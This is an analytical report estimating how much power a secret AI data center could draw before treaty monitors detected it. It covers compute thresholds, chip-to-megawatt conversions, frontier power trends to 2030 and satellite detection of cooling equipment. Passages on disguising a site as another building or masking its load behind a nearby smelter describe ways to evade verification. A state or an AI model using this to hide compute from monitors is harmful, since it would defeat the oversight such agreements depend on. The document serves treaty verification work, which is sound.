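# How large a secret AI data center could be: limits on the power of a single hidden site

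## What has to be estimated, and in what units

An artificial intelligence (AI) data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest now draw as much electricity as a city. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful systems, and most of those agreements would need monitors who know where the large data centers are. A state that wanted to cheat could try to build one in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the name "dark compute" for such undeclared facilities and calls finding them a critical challenge for any agreement. One can roughly estimate how much electricity such a facility could draw before somebody found it, but the choice of units can change the estimate considerably. The same 100,000 chips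 come out at 128 megawatts (MW) or 189 MW, depending on what is counted.

### Why an agreement needs the number

Proposed agreements often set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which training needs permission or is banned. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling for a single training run. Those ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

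A threshold on training compute cannot be enforced if a party can exceed it in a building that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, preventing the diversion of newly made chips, and finding the unmonitored chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other commercial buildings. The largest site that monitors could miss therefore determines the lowest threshold they can enforce. If that site could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would depend on trust.

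Monitors need an estimate of how large a hidden site could be even if they mainly track chips instead of looking for buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow and easy to watch, while secret data centers may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training could let many small sites work as one. This is a good argument about where to send inspectors, but companies and governments will already hold millions of chips when tracking starts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, monitors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. They would still need the estimate to decide when that search has been thorough enough.

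### Chips, clusters and sites

Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and for leading models it now often lasts more than 100 days. Training runs on AI chips, processors that do many multiplications at once. Engineers mount the chips in servers (eight to a server is common), stack the servers in racks, and join the racks by a fast network into a cluster. Most public figures on the size of AI data centers come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. According to its *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

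Computing speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip that is two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. The conversion to operations per second depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a peak of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) works from a draft agreement that uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which the peak is half that. One of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison caps a cluster at 10^19 FLOP per second. That is about 10,000 H100s in the 16-bit format and about 5,000 in the 8-bit one, so a treaty has to name the format.

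In conventional training, every chip works on the same version of the model, and the machines exchange updates after each batch of data. These exchanges are so frequent that it helps to keep the machines close together. Here, a site means one or more buildings close together, under one operator, that can train a model as a single cluster. Epoch AI limits a site to buildings within roughly 10 km of each other and does not require that a network join them. The boundary is not sharp, since EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the electricity industry's research institute with forecasts by Epoch AI, reports synchronised training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Parshall studies covert networks whose members have as few as 16 chips each. Networks of scattered small sites are a separate problem, which a limit on a single large site does not settle.

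### Four quantities that share a unit

A megawatt is a million watts, or roughly what 800 American homes use on average. Published figures for "the power of a data center" can refer to any of four quantities.

IT power is the electricity that reaches the servers and the network and storage equipment. Epoch AI ranks sites by it. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power in March 2026, a PUE of 1.4. A PUE of about 1.3 is typical of the large sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). PUE is ordinarily based on average energy use over a period, and Google's fleet had a PUE of 1.09 on that measure in 2025. Peak PUE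 compares capacities instead, and it tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

Planned capacity is the capacity a site should reach when construction is finished. Epoch AI estimated the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, at 946 MW in June 2026 and projected 1,531 MW for early 2027. Comparing a hidden site with the planned capacity of frontier sites makes it look smaller relative to them than it is at the time.

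The average draw of one training run is a fourth quantity, and usually the smallest. Sites seldom run at full capacity, and Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60–80% of it. Operators also often split a data center among many jobs, so a run may use only part of a site's power, though a run can also span several sites. EPRI's figure of 100–150 MW for the largest training runs of 2025 is the peak capacity of the data centers that hosted them, and the paper adds that a 100 MW site will probably not consume 100 MW around the clock.

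Monitors need to distinguish a site's capacity from its actual draw because different instruments measure them. Satellite photographs show cooling equipment, which engineers size for full load in hot weather, so they indicate capacity. A meter on a power line records the draw. Facility power is the default measure from here on because a site must obtain all of it from somewhere and get rid of nearly all of it as heat.

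### From chips to megawatts

The conversion is a single multiplication:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip × PUE

Most of the possible error is in the middle term. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, because the server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. That gives 1.275 kW per chip, so 100,000 chips would draw about 128 MW at full rating, not counting the building's cooling.

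Real servers draw less than their rated power. Parshall assumes they draw 80% of it and notes that the heaviest measured jobs average at most 76%. At 80%, the 100,000 chips draw 102 MW, and a PUE of 1.3 raises that to about 133 MW. This is close to the rated 128 MW only by coincidence, because the reduction for load and the increase for cooling nearly cancel.

Parshall adds 60% for cooling, from a plausible range of 30–110%, based on small clusters in ordinary buildings with ordinary air conditioning. With that addition, the same chips need about 163 MW. A large purpose-built site should need less cooling power, though a site squeezed into a building meant for something else might not.

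These figures exclude the switches and other equipment between the servers, for which Epoch AI adds 14% to server power. The table shows how much these choices change the result.

| What the figure counts, for 100,000 H100s | MW |
|---|---|
| Servers at full rating, no cooling | 128 |
| Servers at 80% load, PUE 1.3 | 133 |
| Servers at 80% load, cooling overhead of 60% | 163 |
| Servers at full rating, PUE 1.3 | 166 |
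| Servers at full rating, 14% for the network, PUE 1.3 | 189 |

The table's estimates can be checked against xAI's first Memphis data center, where the company trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s. EPRI gives the site's peak capacity as around 150 MW, which falls in the middle of the table. A fair central estimate of the power an operating site draws is 133 MW, which may be a little low because it leaves out the network. The capacity that someone would have to build is closer to 189 MW, though the Memphis case suggests that a hurried builder can manage with less. This spread is tolerable because outsiders seldom know the power of even a declared site much more precisely. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of the IT power of individual sites fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

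Load in this sense is different from utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. Utilisation is often about 40%, and EPRI gives 30–40% for most large runs. A chip at 40% utilisation still draws most of its rated power, because much of the electricity goes into moving data and keeping the machine ready. Utilisation should therefore be used to calculate what a site can train, not how many megawatts it draws.

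### What newer chips change

Each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt, so the power needed per H100e falls. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100e for 15 June 2026, or 0.85 kW per H100e, at a site that runs on Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips. An actual H100 needs about 1.45 kW of IT power, including its share of the server and the network, so the newer chips use roughly 40% less power for the same amount of computing.

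The power and the chip count have to come from the same date. By late November, Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, or 0.84 kW per H100e, almost the same ratio as in June. Dividing the June power by the November chip count would give 0.64 kW and wrongly suggest that the hardware needed about a quarter less power per H100e than it had five months earlier. This mistake is easy to make because Epoch AI's early November ranking still showed the June power figure.

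Some hardware uses less power per H100e than the Colossus 2 average. Parshall calculates 0.66 kW per H100e for a liquid-cooled server with four newer chips. This rating covers only the server, and the comparable figure for Colossus 2 is about 0.75 kW.

With a PUE of 1.3, a site needs about 1.1 kW of facility power per H100e if it has current chips and about 1.9 kW if it has H100s. So 100 MW of facility power supports about 90,000 H100e of current hardware, or 53,000 H100s. These figures refer to power capacity; with the servers at 80% load, 100 MW of actual draw would support a quarter more of either. Koopmanschap and Barten use the common shorthand of 1 kW per H100e when they equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW. This is about right for new chips but too low for old ones once cooling is included.

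A fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing over time as hardware becomes more efficient. EPRI's forecast assumes that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year, and at that rate 100 MW would support about twice as much computing after two years. An agreement that sets a limit in megawatts should state the year it applies to or schedule revisions.

### Concealable power

Concealable power is the largest facility power at which one site has a stated chance of staying undetected for a stated time. It cannot exceed any of three limits, so the lowest of them decides:

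concealable power = min(detection limit, electricity limit, chip limit)

The detection limit is the size above which monitors would probably notice the site. They can use inspectors, informants and what arms-control treaties call national technical means, the satellites and other sensors with which one state watches another without its cooperation. Satellite imagery alone seems to work down to about 10 MW for an undisguised site. The electricity limit is the largest load that a site could run without a power supply that would reveal it. It depends on the local grid, on how much power the site can generate for itself, and on whether there is a nearby host, a larger declared electricity user, such as a smelter, whose load could mask the hidden one. The chip limit is the number of chips a state could obtain outside the tracking system, converted to megawatts by the formula above. Koopmanschap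 and Barten use the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, on the order of a million, as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors would miss sites of up to 40 MW, that a willing smelter could supply 150 MW, and that the state has spare chips for 500 MW. Concealable power is then 40 MW, the smallest of the three limits, and another 100,000 smuggled chips would not change it. In practice the limits are not independent. Satellites can see the power line that supplies a site, so disguising the electricity supply better also raises the detection limit.

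A bare statement that "a state could hide 100 MW" has no definite meaning. Almost any site can stay hidden for a week, and hardly any could count on twenty years. Parshall works with a 95% probability of detection and a window of two years, and the two years follow from how long a covert run would be worth continuing. The argument is that a very long run loses out to a later one that starts with better hardware and methods. The longest run worth starting lasts

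T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. Under a strict agreement Parshall takes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The natural logarithms of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03 add up to about 0.49, which gives T of about 740 days. At today's rates, with hardware improving 1.37-fold and algorithms threefold each year, those two terms alone bring T below nine months. The right window thus depends on how far the agreement slows progress elsewhere.

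A site's chance of staying hidden also falls the longer it has to stay hidden. If a site runs the same risk of discovery every month, a 95% chance of finding it within two years requires a monthly risk of about 12%. The same site would have a 47% chance of staying hidden for six months. This simple model somewhat overstates the monitors' chance of finding the site because it treats each month as independent, when an analyst who has mistaken a building for a warehouse once will probably do so again.

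An estimate of how long a covert site must stay hidden should include construction as well as the training run that follows. Among the sites Epoch AI had followed by late 2025, the time from groundbreaking to 1,000 MW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. xAI reportedly built its first, much smaller Memphis cluster in 122 days.

How high the probability of detection must be is a political choice, one that nuclear inspectors have faced for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency acknowledges in its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), that it cannot provide absolute assurance. It aims instead for credible assurance and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. By that standard, a detection probability well below 95% might be enough if the penalty for being caught were severe.

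### Hiding a site and hiding its purpose

Active concealment is a deliberate effort by a state to hide a site, as opposed to simply not announcing it. The state can try to keep monitors from learning that a building exists, or it can let them see the building and mislead them about its use. For example, monitors might mistake an AI data center for a factory, or attribute its power use to a neighboring smelter. Hundreds of megawatts of cooling equipment are very hard to keep out of sight, but a false explanation for the equipment only has to be plausible. A state might therefore be able to disguise a site that uses much more power than any site it could keep out of sight, so an estimate of concealable power needs to specify which kind of concealment it assumes.

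Cheating at a declared data center is a separate matter. Monitors know the site and its chips, but not whether the operator is secretly running a forbidden training job on them. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate verification goal with its own tools, such as registries of what each chip has done and partial re-runs of declared work. Parshall uses two arms-control terms for the distinction. Completeness means that monitors have accounted for every relevant chip, and correctness means that the declared chips do what their owners say. The IAEA likewise separates undeclared production at declared facilities from undeclared activities elsewhere in a state. It strengthened its checks on completeness in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Concealable power is a measure of completeness,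 so it covers sites that nobody has noticed or that everybody has mistaken for something else, but not declared data centers whose operators lie about the workload.

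## How much power frontier training uses now and may use by 2030

The importance of a hidden site depends on how much power the leading developers use openly. In early 2025, a secret 100 MW data center would have had almost as much power as the world's largest training run used. At the end of 2026, it would have about 6% of the capacity of the largest declared site.

The power of a hidden site can be compared with that of the largest training runs or the largest sites. In early 2025 these two figures were within a factor of three of each other. The largest site has since grown more than fivefold. Public information about sites is current and fairly good, but developers have published so little about their runs that the information on them is more than a year out of date, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a site one run uses.

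### Training runs with known hardware

Outsiders cannot measure a training run's power directly, so they estimate it from the number and type of chips. Estimates therefore exist only for runs whose hardware is known. Epoch AI lists estimates for hundreds of models, including many frontier models, meaning those that used the most training compute at the time of their release. It estimates that training used 4.8 MW for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 19 MW for GPT-4, released in March 2023. EPRI estimates 22 MW for GPT-4, and differences of this size are normal.

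Estimates of the power needed to train Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, differ by a factor of two. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate about 35 MW, the highest for any model up to then, while Epoch AI lists 18 MW. Much of the gap is probably the difference between the capacity a cluster needs, which Cottier and colleagues calculate from the hardware's rated power, and the power it draws. In estimating energy costs, they put the average draw of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, at 43% of rated power, compared with 75% for Nvidia's chips. At 43%, a 35 MW cluster would draw about 15 MW, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

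Probably no single site supplied either amount. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Google trained the first Gemini models on several separate systems. The 35 MW figure is therefore a poor benchmark for one hidden building, although it often appears as the starting point of the trend.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 16,384 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used 22 MW. Meta also had a cluster of 24,576 H100s at the time, which Pilz and colleagues estimate needed 40 MW, including cooling. At the same power per chip, the Llama run would have needed about 27 MW of capacity.

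In September 2024 xAI switched on the 100,000 H100s in its first Memphis data center, now called Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 there drew 110 MW of the site's 150 MW, five times as much as training Llama 3.1.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's next model, Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which works out to 1.26 kW per H100. The average total power depends on how many chips ran at once. On 100,000 H100s, the run would have lasted just over 100 days at about 126 MW. On the 200,000 chips that Colossus 1 had by the spring of 2025, it would have lasted 51 days at 252 MW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses the lower chip count, but EPRI cautions that it is unclear how many chips were online. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

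A capable model can need much less power to train than the largest run of the year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on standard tests with around 10% of the training compute, and EPRI estimates that its training used about 3 MW. Anyone who compares a hidden site only with the largest run will therefore underestimate what a small site can do.

### The largest sites

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each stands on one continuous campus, has chips suited to AI and reaches at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. Government laboratories owned the leading systems at first. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, needed 13 MW in 2019, and its successor Frontier needed 40 MW in 2022. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s took the lead in 2024 but needed no more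 power than Frontier. Colossus 1 reached 150 MW in September 2024 and 300 MW by March 2025.

From that point, Epoch AI has recorded which site had the most computing capacity and when. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, took the lead in June 2025. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus site each held it for a time afterwards. New Carlisle reached about 690,000 H100e in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the site has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (GW), or 1,100 MW, at roughly that size.

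Colossus 2 has led in power capacity since the summer of 2026. It had 946 MW of IT power in June, and Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW by the end of November. At a PUE of 1.3, that is about 1,620 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from early November, assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for operators other than the big cloud companies, which would bring facility power to about 1,740 MW.

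| Date | Run or site | What the figure counts | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Run, estimated draw | 19 |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Run, capacity, several data centers | 35 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Run, estimated draw | 22 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, first phase | Site, facility power | 150 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Run, estimated draw | 110 |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1, second phase | Site, facility power | 300 |
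| 2025 | Grok 4 | Run, average draw if on 100,000 H100s | 126 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Site, facility power | 1,100 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | Site, facility power at PUE 1.3 | 1,230 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Site, facility power at PUE 1.3 | 1,620 |

The figures for Colossus 1 and 2 are more reliable than most because the owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Incomplete coverage is a bigger concern. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. It looked for the largest sites first, so it probably missed few bigger ones, but it concentrated on the United States and acknowledges that it may have overlooked a large facility elsewhere. The largest Chinese site in its data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. Monitors should therefore treat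 the public series as a minimum.

### How much of a site one run uses

Grok 3 is the best public case of a whole site training one model, and the arithmetic supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and EPRI thinks it may have lasted around 120 days, which gives an average of 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The 100,000 H100s had a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so utilisation would have been 34%, well within the normal range. If xAI had used only half of the chips, utilisation would have had to be 68%, which is implausibly high.

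Nothing comparable is public for the gigawatt sites. Epoch AI names three users of Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor), so a single training run is unlikely to occupy all of it for months. New Carlisle has one user, Anthropic. According to EPRI, the full campus will reportedly be able to support one enormous run, but Amazon may use it for smaller jobs if runs of that size prove unnecessary. Companies also overbuild to keep open the option of a larger run.

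Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs required. The true ratio is probably smaller, because they rated each system in its fastest number format, often 8-bit, while developers trained most models of the period in 16-bit, where the same chips are half as fast. Correcting for this alone would reduce the ratio to about five. The ratio can also fall close to one when a developer is in a hurry, as it did with Grok 3.

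The trend in training compute gives another estimate of how much power a frontier run needs now. In November 2025 Epoch AI started from Grok 4's 100,000 H100e, applied fivefold annual growth, and concluded that the largest run in two years would need about 2.5 million H100e. The same reasoning gives 500,000 H100e after one year, or about 550 MW with current chips, which is a third of Colossus 2. No developer has confirmed a run of this size, and the real figure could be 250 MW or 1,000 MW.

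The 550 MW figure for training runs is the relevant one for judging whether a hidden site could keep up with the frontier. The 1,620 MW figure for sites better indicates what a developer could do if it put everything into one model, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

### The forecasts and their methods

The simplest way to project training power is to fit a line to past figures and extend it. Cottier and colleagues did this for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They found that power grew 2.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.6, and projected a 1 GW training run at some point in 2028. At 2.2 times a year, power would rise from 35 MW in December 2023 to 1 GW in early 2028. It would reach 1 GW in mid-2027 at 2.6 times a year, or in early 2029 at 1.9.

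Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the power of leading AI systems instead of training runs. They found that it grew 2.0 times a year (1.6 to 2.2) and projected it from the 300 MW of Colossus 1 to 600 MW in June 2026, 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030. These projections follow from a doubling time of 13 months, which the paper rounds to a year. Doubling exactly every year would give more than 11 GW in 2030, so this small rounding raises the 2030 projection by about a quarter.

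EPRI's 2025 paper breaks the growth into its causes:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Doing the same work over a longer run takes fewer chips at once, and doing it on more efficient hardware takes less electricity. The inputs are compute growth of 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9), run lengths that grow by 10–20% a year, and efficiency gains of 33–52% a year. The lower efficiency figure averages two historical trends, 26% a year for a broad set of chips and 40% for the leading ones. The upper figure adds a one-time doubling of efficiency from training in the 8-bit format, spread over five years.

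EPRI's forecast draws many random combinations of these inputs and gets a central growth rate of 2.6 times a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, that gives 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The arithmetic fits the start of each year, so the 2030 range is for a date about six months earlier than the one for which Pilz and colleagues project 9 GW.

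The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about run length. Runs of notable models have grown longer by 26% a year since 2010, and those of frontier models by around 50% a year since 2018. EPRI expects this growth to slow because it assumes that runs longer than 14 or 15 months are not worth starting. With the same midpoints, power would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year instead of 2.6 if run lengths kept growing by 26%, and by just under 2.0 if they kept growing by 50%. EPRI also concedes that the factors are not independent. A developer that cannot lengthen its runs may accept slower growth in compute instead of building a bigger cluster.

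Other forecasts from those years gave similar figures. Sevilla and colleagues examined the supply of power, chips and data in 2024 and concluded that compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. Epoch AI summarizes the power requirement as over 5 GW, and Pilz and colleagues cite it as 6 GW. A 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute, estimated about the same size as Pilz and colleagues did for the system behind the largest run of 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because they share much of their data and several of their authors, and all of them extend the same exponential trend.

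The 2026 forecasts rely more on construction already under way. Epoch AI includes a future site only if building has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. The largest on its list is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925 MW and OpenAI's New Mexico site at 1,750 MW. This method cannot be used to forecast 2030, because builders have not yet started most of the sites that will matter then.

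### How the older forecasts have done

Only the near-term forecasts can be checked so far, and they were too low. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2026 would have 600 MW and 500,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had about 1,230 MW of facility power and 1.1 million H100e that month, which put the industry roughly a year ahead of the projection. One reason is that their trend includes government machines, which grew more slowly. They noted that company-owned systems alone would have given higher values.

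Cottier and colleagues' trend line gives 90 MW for February 2025, when Grok 3 was released. Grok 3's cluster had a capacity of 150 MW, about eight months ahead of the trend. Cottier and colleagues also projected a 1 GW training run in 2028, and EPRI projected 1–2 GW by 2028. Neither projection can be checked yet, but sites large enough for such runs already existed in 2026.

In November 2025, Epoch AI correctly forecast that the first gigawatt site would open early in 2026. Estimates of the whole industry's power were less accurate. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* later put the total at about 30 GW for the last quarter of that year. An error that large in the starting point matters more than any disagreement over growth rates.

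Company plans have a mixed record. In August 2025 EPRI listed OpenAI's Abilene site for 1.2 GW in 2026. The site now has 824 MW of IT power, or 1.15 GW in total at its PUE of 1.4, so it is almost exactly on schedule. Meta expected 1.5 GW at its Hyperion site in Louisiana by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI now expects the site to start up at the beginning of 2028. Microsoft paused the later phases of its Wisconsin project in January 2025, but that site is now the largest under construction. Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 GW by 2027. The prediction wasn't tied to a specific site, and no single site on Epoch AI's list will be close to 5 GW by then.

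### An extrapolation to 2030

If power starts at P and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches P × g^t after t years. The table uses this formula to project power to June 2030, starting from the last training run whose hardware is well known and from the largest site today.

| Growth per year | Largest run, from 150 MW at the start of 2025 | Largest site, from 1.62 GW in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
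| 1.5 times | 1.4 GW | 6.9 GW |
| 2.0 times | 6.8 GW | 19 GW |
| 2.2 times | 11 GW | 27 GW |

The historical growth rates give implausible results when they start from today's largest site. Pilz and colleagues expect hardware for a 9 GW system to cost about $200 billion and the buildings another $10 billion per gigawatt, for a total of about $32 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle, $35 billion for 1.1 GW, is about the same per gigawatt. At that rate, a 19 GW site would cost over $600 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate program is a $500 billion plan for slightly more than 9 GW across seven American sites by 2029.

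Growth of 1.5 times a year fits the construction data much better. It is almost exactly the rate needed to go from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in November 2026 to Fairwater Wisconsin's 2,263 MW in spring 2028. That would be a clear slowdown, since Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for a single site's power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. Existing sites could still expand faster than planned. But large sites take one to three and a half years to build, so a much bigger one planned for early 2028 would probably be visible by now.

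A reasonable planning figure for the largest single site in mid-2030 is therefore 7 GW, with a range of about 4 to 10 GW if growth is between 1.3 and 1.65 times a year. This is close to the older forecasts for 2030, which underestimated 2026 but assumed faster growth afterward.

The power of the largest run is harder to estimate. If the run uses between a third and all of the largest site's power, it would draw 2–7 GW in 2030. A run of 11 GW would almost certainly have to span several sites. A hidden 100 MW site would have 1–5% of the largest run's power in 2030, compared with perhaps a fifth today.

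### What could bend the curve

Forecasters mention electricity supply more than any other obstacle. The ten largest power plants in the United States have capacities of 3 to 7 GW, according to Cottier and colleagues, so a 7 GW data center would need the full output of the biggest one. Pilz and colleagues know of no industrial facility that uses several gigawatts, and they expect power to limit growth before chips or money do. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) names supply-chain problems, local opposition and new legislation as further obstacles. Uptime nevertheless counted 84 new proposals for data centers of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026.

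Most of that capacity may never run. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be in use. This is pessimistic, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans. It also covers proposals, while Epoch AI's list consists of sites where work has started. Still, comparing a hidden site with announced capacity would make the hidden site look far too small.

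If one site cannot get enough power, developers can split a training run among several. Google already does this, and EPRI reports that network delays are in principle short enough to synchronize data centers thousands of miles apart. Splitting a run requires long fiber-optic links and loses some efficiency. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across about a dozen sites, but judged that developers would probably build sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading runs out would slow the growth of the largest site without slowing the growth of the largest run, so the largest site's power would gradually stop being a useful proxy for the power used in frontier training.

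So far, developers have used more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to use less power. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more computing per watt than the H100, which preceded it by two years. Since August 2024, computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times a year, and the difference matches the improvement in chips. The next sites continue the pattern. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have about 3.7 million H100e and 1,632 MW of IT power, which is 0.44 kW per H100e, or about half the ratio at Colossus 2. Computing could therefore keep growing at the same rate even if growth in power slows.

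The last uncertainty is how much of the sites' computing will go to training. Most training compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of mostly human-written text. Developers now put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and into inference, which means running finished models. EPRI argues that neither shift will end the growth of training, because reinforcement learning also improves with scale and better-trained models make inference more productive. Evidence on how companies divide their computing is limited and old. OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was $3 billion on training and $2 billion on inference, while a 2022 paper from Facebook reported that 20% of AI power capacity went to training and 70% to inference.

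Inference does not need one large, tightly connected cluster. Reinforcement learning may need one less than pretraining does, because much of the work is generating separate attempts. A company could own a 7 GW site in 2030 and never use more than a fraction of it for a single run. In that case, the gap in training power between a hidden site and the frontier would be smaller than the gap in site capacity.

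## What size of site satellites can find

Unannounced sites are easiest to find when their owners have done nothing to disguise them. Satellite photographs seem good enough to identify such a site as a data center if it draws more than about 10 MW, less than 1% of the power of Colossus 2. The evidence for that figure is a test of whether software can recognize data centers in images, but recognizing a data center is much easier than finding one among millions of other buildings.

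### From cooling equipment to megawatts

A data center building looks much like a warehouse from above, but most of the equipment that removes its heat stands outdoors. Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to a site's power. Substations are less dependable. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, notes that a substation next to a data center may serve something else, and that in hot countries the substation may be indoors.

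To estimate power, an analyst first works out which kind of cooling equipment is in the picture. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, are blocks with a few large fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. The analyst then counts the units and fans and measures the fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 cm or less. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. A simple formula then gives the site's IT power:

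IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW of cooling under standard conversions. Cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

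Most estimates are rougher than this. Going by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit might remove half or twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Photographs don't show how fast the fans turn. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its model's result was 77% to 118% of that value. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same data. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Memphis site range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

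Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin that turned out to be air-cooled. The resulting estimate was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Analysts can catch many such mistakes in the United States by checking permits, since backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that states their number and capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Monitors will have no permits for a site that a government has kept secret. An error of a factor of two in either direction is more realistic for them than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI usually achieves, so a site they estimate at 50 MW might be as small as 25 MW or as large as 100 MW.

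### Why small sites look ordinary

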